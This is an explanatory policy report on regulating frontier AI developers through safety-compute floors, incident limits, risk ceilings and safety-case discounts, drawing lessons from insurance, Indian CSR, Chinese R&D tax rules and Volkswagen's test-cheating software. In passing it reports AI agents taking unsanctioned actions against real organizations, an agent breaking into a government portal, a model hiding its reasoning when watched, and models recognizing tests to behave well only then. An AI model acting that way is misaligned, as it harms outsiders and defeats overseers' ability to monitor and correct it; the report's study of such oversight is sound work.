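Counting real incidents avoids the problem of artificial tests, but a rule has to specify what to count. While testing models in 2026, UK AISI found that its own agents had acted against real people and organizations. It declared one security incident, which involved 10 of 122 runs and 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. A limit of five a year would allow this if the regulator counted incidents, but not if it counted runs or actions.

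The incident count also depends on how thoroughly someone looks. UK AISI reviewed the full set of runs with automated scans and expert readers. A company that did less would record fewer incidents, so a limit on incidents needs an independent search of the logs. Harm to outsiders is harder to hide. In September, for example, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

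Existing rules require some of the necessary reports. Under the European code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two, and must include an analysis of the root cause. California's list of reportable incidents includes a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls. Kodama and Chen note that the list excludes behavior in tests designed to elicit deception, which sensibly avoids punishing companies for testing.

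### Risk estimates and compute audits

A ceiling on estimated risk would combine all this evidence into a single probability. The AI Futures Project accepts that such estimates are subjective. Nobody seems to have published numerical estimates by several independent assessors of one company's risk over the same period, so we don't know how much they would disagree. The weight given to each assessor can also determine whether a company passes. In the earlier example, estimates of 0.5%, 1% and 1.9% passed a 1% ceiling because the regulator gave the most optimistic assessor half the weight. With equal weights, the average would be 1.13% and the company would have to stop.

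Adding assessors helps if their mistakes are unrelated. But they would all see much the same evidence, so if a model recognized the tests and behaved well during them, the assessors could all be too optimistic.

Compute audits have errors too, and the 6% that Dean and Larsen think possible is large compared with a safety floor. But an auditor who doubts a figure can go back to the logs, find a mislabeled job and correct the total. Nobody can check an estimate of takeover risk this way. By the sampling formula, confirming that the monthly risk is below 1% would take about 300 company-months without a takeover. With three companies, that is more than eight years, and a single takeover would end the test.

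The AI Futures Project would ideally set limits at several levels of harm, from catastrophes to extinction. Using several levels could help because assessors could also forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as agents breaking into outside systems. After a year, the regulator could compare the forecasts with what happened and give more weight to the most accurate assessors. Skill at predicting break-ins may not carry over to predicting takeovers, but a record of these forecasts would be better than none.

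For now, an enforcer could rely on demonstrations that a model can do something dangerous, on reported incidents and on the results of tests registered in advance. It could also check whether a company ran the monitors it promised, which version of a model outside testers saw and how long they had with it. It could not rely on claims that a model has no hidden aims or that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million.

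When the evidence is inconclusive, as Apollo's was for Astra, the burden of proof decides the outcome. A regulator that had to prove danger could not have blocked Astra. If OpenAI had had to prove Astra safe, it might have waited a long time, because nobody yet knows how to produce better evidence.

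## How firms have responded to similar rules in other industries

No AI company has worked under a legal safety floor or a ceiling on estimated risk, so predictions about how developers would respond come mostly from theory. Companies in other industries have been subject to similar rules for years, and economists have measured how they responded. Most of them complied at least in part, but often in ways lawmakers hadn't wanted.

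### American health insurers

The Affordable Care Act, the US health law of 2010, sets a percentage floor for insurers. Since 2011, insurers have had to spend at least 80% of premiums from individuals and small employers, and 85% of premiums from large employers, on medical claims and quality improvement. This share is called the medical loss ratio. The rest pays for administration, marketing and profit. Insurers that fall short must refund the difference to their customers.

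Suppose an insurer must spend at least 80% of premiums on claims. If it collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims, it owes a $1 refund. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, point out that the insurer pays the full cost of holding claims below $80, for example by bargaining with hospitals, but keeps none of the savings. Congress wanted the rule to lower premiums, but the rule weakens an insurer's incentive to control costs.

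The economists used annual data from 2005 to 2013 on 184 insurers selling to individuals, counting a company separately in each state. They compared insurers whose ratios had averaged below the floor in the five years before the rule with insurers that already met it. The table shows how the first group's results changed relative to the second's, after allowing for earlier trends.

| Change among insurers that had been below the floor | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
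|---|---|---|---|
| Medical loss ratio | +6.6 points | +8.2 points | +9.4 points |
| Claims per customer | +4.8% | +9.5% | +11.2% |
| Premiums per customer | −3.6% | −1.0% | −0.8% |

Over the three years the ratio rose by 7.3 points on average, close to the 8 points by which these insurers had been falling short. They complied mainly by paying more in claims, about 7% more on average, while the changes in premiums were too small to distinguish from zero. For insurance sold through employers, the estimated rise in claims was only 2%, and it was imprecise.

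Relabeling explains little of this. Insurers may count spending on quality improvement toward the ratio, which gives them a reason to reclassify office costs as quality improvement, but that spending came to only about 1% of premiums. All the permitted adjustments together raised the ratios of insurers that owed refunds by only about 2 percentage points more than those of other insurers.

The study doesn't show whether the extra spending was wasted. Insurers may have bargained less hard with doctors, ended up with sicker customers or offered more generous coverage, which could be worth the money. Other parts of the health law also took effect around 2011, and the method can't detect effects that were the same for both groups. But claims at the affected insurers broke sharply from their earlier trend as soon as the rule began, which is hard to explain without it.

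Like the insurer with $79 in claims, an AI developer below a safety floor would gain nothing from doing the same safety work with fewer resources. Insurers raised spending rather than lower premiums, which suggests that developers would prefer adding safety work to cutting capability research. They would have less freedom to do so, because their chip supply is fixed in the short run and the extra safety compute has to be taken from serving customers or from capability research.

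The insurance rule was easier to apply and study than a safety floor would be. A medical claim is a bill for treating a particular patient, while specialists disagree about whether a good deal of AI research counts as safety work. State regulators had also long collected insurers' figures in a standard format. With 184 insurers, some already above the floor, the economists had a comparison group. If the handful of frontier developers all came under the same floor on the same day, researchers could not measure its effect nearly as well.

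The history of the rule also shows why it's important to check what companies actually did. Before the federal law, 29 states had their own minimum ratios, but regulators generally applied them to the costs insurers projected when asking to raise premiums, and didn't later enforce them against actual costs. Even in states with a minimum of 75% or more for individual insurance, over 40% of coverage in 2010 was with insurers that missed it. A safety floor would probably fail in the same way if auditors checked it against a developer's planned budget instead of its compute logs.

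### Payments inside one company

UnitedHealth Group owns both UnitedHealthcare, the largest American health insurer, and Optum, which oversees more than 90,000 physicians. *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) used federal price data to compare what the insurer pays Optum and other practices for the same care. UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices about 17% more than other practices in the same region. In markets where the insurer had a share of at least 25%, the gap was 61%, according to Healthcare Dive.

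An insurer would normally avoid paying above the market rate, but Arnold told the Brown University School of Public Health (2025) that when the insurer and the provider have the same owner, the money just moves within one company. Suppose an insurer collects $1,000 in premiums and pays $760 in claims, including $250 to doctors its parent company owns. Claims are 76% of premiums, below the 80% minimum, so it owes $40 in refunds. If it pays those doctors 17% more, claims rise to $802.50, which is above the minimum, and it owes no refund. The parent company keeps the $40, and patients get no extra care.

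This example shows how the method would work, but the study doesn't prove that UnitedHealth used it for this purpose. Higher payments to Optum could also pressure independent practices to sell. The researchers looked at a single point in time and did not accuse the company of breaking the law. UnitedHealth strongly disputed the findings and said it pays Optum and other providers at similar rates.

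A floor counted in dollars would give any AI developer whose parent company supplies its chips, as Google does for Google DeepMind, the same opportunity to inflate its spending through internal prices. Comparing those prices with market rents for chips would help expose any overcharging.

### A three-year average

Since 2014, insurers have had to meet the ratio on a three-year average instead of each year, according to Mark Farrah Associates' *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio*. Cicala and his coauthors' data end in 2013, so their results cover only the annual test and can't show whether averaging changed insurers' behavior.

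Averaging lets a very profitable year affect refunds in later years. *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026) attributes the record refunds of $2.5 billion in 2020 and $2.1 billion in 2021 largely to high profits in 2018, though people also used less care than expected during the pandemic. Insurers in the individual market spent an average of 93% of their 2025 premiums on claims, but some may still owe refunds in 2026 because the calculation also includes 2023 and 2024.

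A three-year average would work much less well for a developer whose compute was doubling every six months. Its research compute would quadruple each year, so the three years would have weights of 1, 4 and 16, and the first would make up less than 5% of the total. The developer could do no safety work in the first year and still meet a three-year floor of 20% by using 21% of its research compute for safety in the other two. Insurers' premiums grow far more slowly, so a bad year remains a large part of the average until it drops out.

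### India's 2% rule

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires larger companies to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education, health and the environment, or explain why they spent less. The rule took effect in the fiscal year that ended in March 2015. *Beyond disclosure*, a paper on the law, reports that the rule was expected to cover more than 3,000 companies and about $2 billion in spending.

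The theory that a floor can become a ceiling predicts that companies already spending more than the floor will cut back. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) tested this in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, using India's 100 largest companies, which already had to disclose their social responsibility spending the year before the rule began. They found spending figures for that year and the rule's first year for 55 companies that were profitable in both.

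| Companies' spending before the rule | Number | Average share of profit, before and after | Total spending in rupees, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8%, then 1.5% | 14.1 billion, then 22.6 billion |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7%, then 2.2% | 16.4 billion, then 13.0 billion |
| All | 55 | | 30.6 billion, then 35.6 billion |

Total spending rose by about 16%. The ten generous companies cut their spending by 3.4 billion rupees, which offset 40% of the 8.5 billion that the other companies added.

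This is weak evidence, because ten companies is a small group and all 55 came under the rule at once. Unusually high spenders might also have drifted back toward the average without any law. Dharmapala and Khanna checked this by looking at companies that had spent between 1% and 2%. These were already at or above the typical level, so a drift toward the average should have lowered their spending, but it rose by about 0.4 percentage points. After the rule, companies also clustered at exactly 2%, which they had not done the year before.

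Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that generous companies cut back because their spending had been a way to earn a reputation. A company that gave 4% when others gave nothing stood out, but once everyone gives 2%, it might have to give 8% to stand out as much, and it may decide that this costs too much. The official figure may also have become a natural target, or the legal requirement may have weakened the motivation of managers who had given out of conviction. *Choosing Beyond Compliance Over Dormancy* (Jain, Desai and colleagues, 2023) also studied how companies with high voluntary spending responded, and its title suggests a less discouraging answer.

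Reputation also seems to have mattered for the companies that increased their spending. In a larger sample of nearly 4,000 companies, those under the rule became less likely to advertise. Some may have treated social spending as another way to win goodwill and paid for it out of the advertising budget. India's rules exclude spending that is part of a company's normal business, but companies can still choose the causes that do most for their image. Similarly, an AI developer would probably choose safety work that helps its products.

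The duty to comply or explain was a weak one. Among 53 of the large companies, only about a third spent the full 2%, and nearly all the others gave an explanation. Dharmapala and Khanna found the reasons short on detail and often unconvincing. Companies said that the requirement was new or that they hadn't had time to find worthy causes, and several promised to make up the shortfall later. A developer excused from a safety floor whenever it had no good project ready could offer the same reasons every year. (The Indian fine for giving no acceptable explanation was also tiny, at 10,000 rupees, or about $150, plus 1,000 rupees a day.)

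How far a safety floor would reduce the most careful developers' effort depends on where lawmakers set it. Indian companies that had been giving more than the minimum cut about 70% of the excess. If Anthropic, which reported a share of about 6%, did the same under a floor of 5% of research compute, its share would fall to about 5.3%. Under a 20% floor, it would have no excess to cut. Anthropic should also be less likely than an Indian manufacturer to cut back, because its reasons for doing safety work go beyond its image: a model that escaped its control would harm the company directly.

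### China's research threshold

From 2008, China's InnoCom program let companies pay 15% income tax instead of the standard 25% if they spent enough of their sales on research and development. The minimum was 3%, 4% or 6%, with the highest threshold for the smallest companies. Companies also had to meet some looser conditions, such as employing enough graduates, and pass a special audit.

A company gets the full tax cut once its research spending reaches the threshold. Suppose a large company has sales of 1 billion yuan and a taxable profit of 100 million. If it raises research spending from 2.9% to 3% of sales, it spends another 1 million yuan and saves 10 million in tax.

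Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing companies a year from 2008 to 2011. They found large clusters of companies just above each threshold. Small companies clustered only at 6%, medium ones only at 4% and large ones only at 3%. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low tax rates before 2008, showed no clustering then but began to cluster at 3% after the government abolished those rates.

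The economists compared the actual spending pattern with an estimate of what it would have been without the program. They calculated that the program raised reported research spending in 2011 by 25% among large companies near the threshold, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

Some of this was relabeling of other expenses as research. In Chinese accounts, research is a subcategory of administrative expenses, alongside managers' salaries, business travel and office equipment. The economists found that companies' other administrative expenses dropped suddenly at each research spending threshold. For large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Companies that qualify may differ from the rest in other ways, so the drop alone doesn't measure relabeling. The economists therefore modeled how companies choose between real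 research and relabeling, and estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabeled. They acknowledge that some of the drop could be honest, as when a company moves money into research or counts research it had previously missed.

If about a quarter of the large lab's reported safety work were relabeled in the same way, only about 152 of its 200 units would be real safety work, which is 15% of its research compute instead of 20%. This is only a rough estimate. Relabeling might be easier in AI, because the same project often improves both safety and capability, whereas a business trip is easy to tell apart from research. But a regulator with five or ten developers to watch could examine individual projects, which Chinese tax officials could hardly do for every company in the country.

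The economists also checked whether companies underreported sales, since the threshold was a percentage of sales and a lower figure would make it easier to reach. They found no sign of this. One likely reason is that Chinese tax authorities keep invoices from each company's business partners, so a false sales figure would conflict with other companies' records. Managers also want high sales because their bosses judge them by sales. Cloud providers' records could similarly be used to check what a developer reports about its rented chips. No cloud provider would have records for a developer that owns its chips, and that developer would gain from underreporting its capability research.

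The study also found that when relabeling is easy, a threshold can stimulate real research at a lower cost to the government than a tax credit for every unit of research, because officials have to audit only the companies that apply. Any floor that applied only to frontier developers would likewise limit the number of companies to audit, whether or not it had a sharp threshold.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

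Firms can't meet an outcome requirement by relabeling spending, but they can cheat on the test that measures the outcome. American law limits how much a car may emit per mile of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and lets manufacturers decide how to meet the limit. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests for about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since the 2009 model year. The cars' software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to recognize an official test, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million of its cars worldwide had such software, and in 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in American penalties.

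Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while the third car, from another manufacturer, generally met it. Regulators would not have found the cheating by repeating their own test, which the cars would have passed every time. One case can't show how often companies cheat, but this one does show that a large company with a famous brand will risk billions of dollars to pass a test that it can't pass honestly at an acceptable price.

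The method used to detect Volkswagen's cheating carries over only partly to AI. Exhaust is the same physical quantity on the road as in the laboratory, so better measurement settled the dispute. A regulator can similarly sample a developer's real customer traffic or its internal agents' work, but some of the worst behavior may be too rare to appear in a sample. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the software on purpose, so prosecutors could charge people. An AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone at the company intending it, as some models seem to have done already, and a law that punishes only deliberate deception would not cover such cases.

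### Exhaust limits that worked

The limits that Volkswagen evaded have still worked overall. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023), the economists Jacobsen, Sallee, Shapiro and van Benthem studied half a century of data on American vehicles. Air pollution per mile from new vehicles has fallen by more than 99% since the standards began in 1967. The economists used several research designs to separate the effect of the standards from other possible causes, such as improving technology, and concluded that the standards produced most of the decline.

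The long-run fall in vehicle emissions is strong evidence that an outcome requirement can work on an industry that would rather not comply. The government set a limit, tightened it repeatedly, and left manufacturers to find the technology and decide how much to spend on it. Volkswagen's fraud lasted more than six years but had little effect on the trend, because the cars involved were far less than 1% of the vehicles on American roads.

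Car regulators can correct their mistakes. Too much exhaust from one model harms people gradually, and officials can measure it, recall the cars and tighten the next standard. A manufacturer also sells thousands of nearly identical cars, so testing a few gives good evidence about the rest. A limit on how often attackers defeat a model's safeguards comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because testers can count the failures and repeat the test after each update. The conditions don't hold for a limit on the chance of an AI takeover, because regulators might be unable to correct the rule after the first clear failure.

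The exhaust standards apply only to new vehicles and do nothing to get old ones off the road, though older vehicles now produce most of the pollution. A standard that AI developers had to meet only when releasing a model would likewise not cover models already in use, including downloaded copies that outsiders could keep running after the rules became stricter.

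## Combining effort floors with proof of results

The case for combining effort floors with proof of results is that each rule guards against the other's failure. An AI developer could meet an effort floor with useless safety work, or pass a safety test with a dangerous model. Similarly, American health insurers met their spending floor mostly by paying more in claims, and Volkswagen passed its emissions tests with cars that polluted on the road.

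Suppose the large lab meets a 20% floor by using 200 units a month to rerun the same tests, and learns nothing from them. If outside testers then catch its model breaking out of a sandbox, the lab fails an outcome requirement regardless of how much compute it has used. Now suppose the model behaves well only because it recognizes the tests. The lab passes the outcome requirement, but the floor still makes it do 200 units of safety work a month, some of which may reveal the problem. A lawmaker who doesn't know which failure is more likely may therefore want both requirements.

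An effort floor matters most for dangers that nobody can measure yet. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. A clean result from such a model is a poor reason to stop looking for problems. Still, a lab could do useless research on a model that hides its faults, and neither an effort floor nor an outcome requirement would catch it.

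### Four combinations

| Combination | Rule | What the regulator has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The greater of a quantity and a share | S ≥ max(M, aR) | Safety effort and research compute |
| A discount for an accepted safety case | S ≥ aR, falling to bR once a reviewer accepts the case | Safety effort, research compute and the quality of the case |
| A surcharge after failures | S ≥ (a + kN)R, where N is the number of recent failures and k the surcharge for each | Safety effort, research compute, failed tests and incidents |
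| A default floor | S ≥ aR until the regulator can judge results, then measured risk ≤ r | Safety effort and research compute at first, and risk later |

### The greater of a quantity and a share

If every lab must devote 10 units a month or 20% of its research compute to safety work, whichever is greater, the large, medium and small labs must devote 200, 40 and 10 units. Ten units is half of the small lab's research compute. A cap of 30% of research compute would reduce the small lab's requirement to 6 units and leave the other two unchanged.

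European companies already face rules of this kind. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the maximum fine for banned AI practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower amount, which protects them much as a cap would. But an auditor would have to work out a company's research compute, whereas its turnover is already in its accounts.

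The capped rule has an odd effect on growing labs.

| Research compute per month | Safety work required | Extra safety work per extra unit of capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33 units | 30% of research compute | 0.43 |
| 33 to 50 units | 10 units | None |
| Above 50 units | 20% of research compute | 0.25 |

The smallest labs must add the most safety work when they expand. The cap also weakens the minimum where it might be needed. Because the cap is 30% of research compute, a lab that stopped all research but kept selling a dangerous model would owe nothing. Setting the cap at 15% of all compute would fix this. The small lab would still owe 6 units, and if it gave up research, it would owe 3 for the 20 units that serve its customers.

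### A discount for an accepted safety case

Suppose the large lab's floor drops from 20% to 10% once a reviewer accepts its safety case. The discount frees 100 units a month, worth about $100 million, so the lab has more reason to gather good evidence than it would have under a plain floor. This is a partial safe harbor, a rule that reduces a company's duty once the company meets a condition.

A reviewer whose decision is worth that much will come under pressure. Under ARI's blueprint, accredited private examiners could eventually check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is good enough. By the same reasoning, the government should decide whether a safety case earns a discount. ARI thinks there is no healthy market of independent examiners yet. If one develops, ARI would let the company choose one examiner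 for each type of risk and have the government assign another.

Today's outside assessors don't have that kind of authority. According to thezvi, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets it publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused. A reviewer deciding on a discount should be able to count missing evidence against the company.

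An accepted case also goes out of date. The Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a one-year approval covers as much progress as a two-year approval would have covered before. The discount should therefore end when the company trains or starts using a substantially stronger model, or after a few months, whichever comes first.

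New evidence should be able to end it sooner. Apollo plans to assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

- training didn't reward them for working against their developers;
- strong tests don't provoke such behavior;
- they haven't attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

If a safety case needs all four claims, evidence against any one of them should cancel the discount. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of surviving the year, the chance that all four survive is only 66%, so a company would be unwise to order its chips on the assumption that the discount will last. The regulator would also need to hear about contrary evidence quickly. ARI would require developers to report, within four business days, material changes in how far they have automated AI research, and a similar deadline would suit evidence against a safety case.

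The discount's biggest flaw is that it shifts effort toward the risks reviewers can test. Suppose the large lab puts 60 units a month into the tests and safeguards that support its case, and 140 into other problems, such as how to recognize a model with hidden aims. When its floor drops to 100 units, it can't cut the 60 without risking the discount, so it cuts the 140 to 40. The lab has shown that it can handle known risks, and in return it is allowed to do less work on unknown ones, which were the main reason for having a floor.

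So the lab should still face some floor, and it should cover work outside the safety case. If the lab had to keep 100 units for that work, it would do 160 in total and save 40 units. The reward would be smaller, about $40 million a month, but the lab would earn it by finding cheaper ways to control known risks rather than by neglecting the rest.

A regulator could also reward good evidence with less paperwork. In ARI's plan, a company that complies with the federal rules automatically satisfies state rules that are equivalent or weaker. That saves the company money without reducing its safety work.

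### A year with one pass and one failure

To see how a discount and a surcharge work together, suppose the large lab uses 1,000 units of research compute a month all year. Its floor is 20% by default, 10% with an accepted safety case, and 30% for six months after a serious failure. A reviewer accepts the lab's safety case at the end of March. At the end of August, outside testers find that the lab's model can escape its sandbox.

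| Months | Status | Units required per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | No accepted case | 200 | 600 |
| April to August | Case accepted | 100 | 500 |
| September to December | Case cancelled, surcharge applies | 300 | 1,200 |
| Whole year | | | 2,300 |

The total is 19% of the year's research compute, almost the same as under a plain 20% floor. But the lab did the least safety work in the five months when it was relying on a mistaken safety case. The regulator could require the lab to make up the reduction, which would add 500 units and bring the year to 23%. This makes sense if the lab left out evidence, but less so if the reviewer saw everything and missed the problem too.

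In September the lab's requirement triples at once, and its safety team may not have good projects ready for the extra 200 units. Phasing in the increase over a month or two would waste less compute. The immediate remedy is for the lab to stop using the model until it fixes the sandbox, and that doesn't need much compute. A law should explicitly require this pause, or the lab might treat the extra requirement as permission to carry on. Under ARI's proposal, when a company and its regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment would halt until they resolve the dispute. In an emergency, officials could also order a halt that would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

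If the lab had found the escape itself and not reported it, it would have saved 200 units a month, or about $200 million. That is 200 times SB 53's maximum fine for a violation. A surcharge therefore needs outside testers and independent searches of the logs, and perhaps a smaller increase for companies that report their own failures.

Without these, the companies that looked hardest for failures would pay the most. IFP wants any policy in this area to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. Running the same outside tests at every company would help. ARI's plan is gentler. An incident report or a whistleblower can prompt a special examination, and the company has to do more only if the examiners find something wrong.

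### The order of adoption

Congress could start with a floor and replace it with outcome requirements once officials can measure results, but it would have to decide who makes the switch. Companies that expected to pass would want the switch early, and a cautious regulator might never make it. Congress could borrow a method from ARI's plan for private examiners, which would require a named official to certify, against fixed criteria and for one type of risk at a time, that enough competent examiners exist. A regulator could likewise switch to measured results for hacking, which testers can already measure fairly well, years before doing so for hidden aims.

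The AI Futures Project proposes a sequence of its own, from the simplest rules to the hardest.

1. A temporary pause, perhaps enforced by requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers. The group might skip this step if catastrophic abilities seem far enough away.
2. Either the compute minimums, at 70% for customers and 25% for safety, or the limit on using models less than nine months old for AI research. The group recommends picking only one of these.
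3. The ceiling on monthly risk, which the group prefers but thinks needs more preparation.

Taken literally, the pause leaves no compute for safety research. The group would like to include a safety minimum but thinks it would complicate enforcement.

During the second step, the government would measure capabilities and adjust the minimums. If models were improving too fast, for example, it could raise the customer minimum from 70% to 73%, which would cut the compute left for capability research from 5% to 2%. These adjustments would depend on measured capabilities rather than safety, so a company with unusually good safeguards would get no relief until the third step.

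The group doesn't say whether the safety minimum would stay in force alongside a risk ceiling. Its worry that long-run safety research would be neglected under a ceiling is a good reason to keep the minimum.

The group has since become more impatient. In August its members disagreed about whether to slow development sharply at once. On December 1, Lifland wrote that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, followed by a very hard push to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he wrote, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, while the August proposal estimated that American rules alone could gain at most about one year. On those estimates, the United States may not have time to work through all three steps by itself.

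Dean and Larsen would follow their audited reports with the 15% cap. They think the year it gains would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a default limit that would lift once safety research produced results. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's plan for shared limits on development, based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a set milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence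 Metric* (2026) notes that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, which are the hard parts of any safe harbor. The plan also requires no safety effort while the limit holds, so a company could wait for its rivals to reach the milestone.

Sequences like these need protection against backsliding. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. ARI's minimum standards could only rise. The technical requirements might change as methods improved, but each review would have to keep the public at least as safe as the last. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next round. A required share of compute should be allowed to fall, because a regulator might want to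 lower it after a takeoff or if the extra compute turned out to be useless.

### Loopholes and paperwork

A combined rule would mean more paperwork for companies and more disputes. A company following Dean and Larsen's suggestion would publish 26 compute reports a year. ARI would add four confidential filings on automated research, and OpenAI has proposed structured safety documents before each frontier reinforcement learning run. Companies could also exploit the way the rules connect, for example by getting a safety case accepted just before a big training run, or by relabeling projects so that the same work counts toward both a safety minimum and a safety case. The few organizations able to judge a safety case may also be the ones auditing compute.

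Lifland replies that a rule about safeguards needs compute records anyway, to show that a company isn't training a forbidden model or running agents without monitors on hidden chips. A regulator that already collects these records for an outcome requirement could add an effort floor with fairly little extra work, but it would still have to decide which research counts as safety work.

Whether combining rules adds loopholes depends on whether a company must satisfy both rules or only one. Suppose a dishonest company has a 20% chance of fooling the compute auditor and a 10% chance of fooling the safety reviewer, and the two chances are independent. It gets away with cheating 2% of the time if it must satisfy both, and 28% of the time if either one is enough. A floor plus an outcome requirement makes the company satisfy both. A safe harbor that removed the whole floor would be closer to the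 second case, because a company could escape the floor by fooling the reviewer alone.

In practice the chances would be related, since a company that hides chips from one inspector can hide them from the other. The comparison still suggests that if the law becomes too complicated, a regulator could drop the discount first and keep the floor and the test. Westover and Sheffield would similarly drop exceptions that proved too hard to judge.
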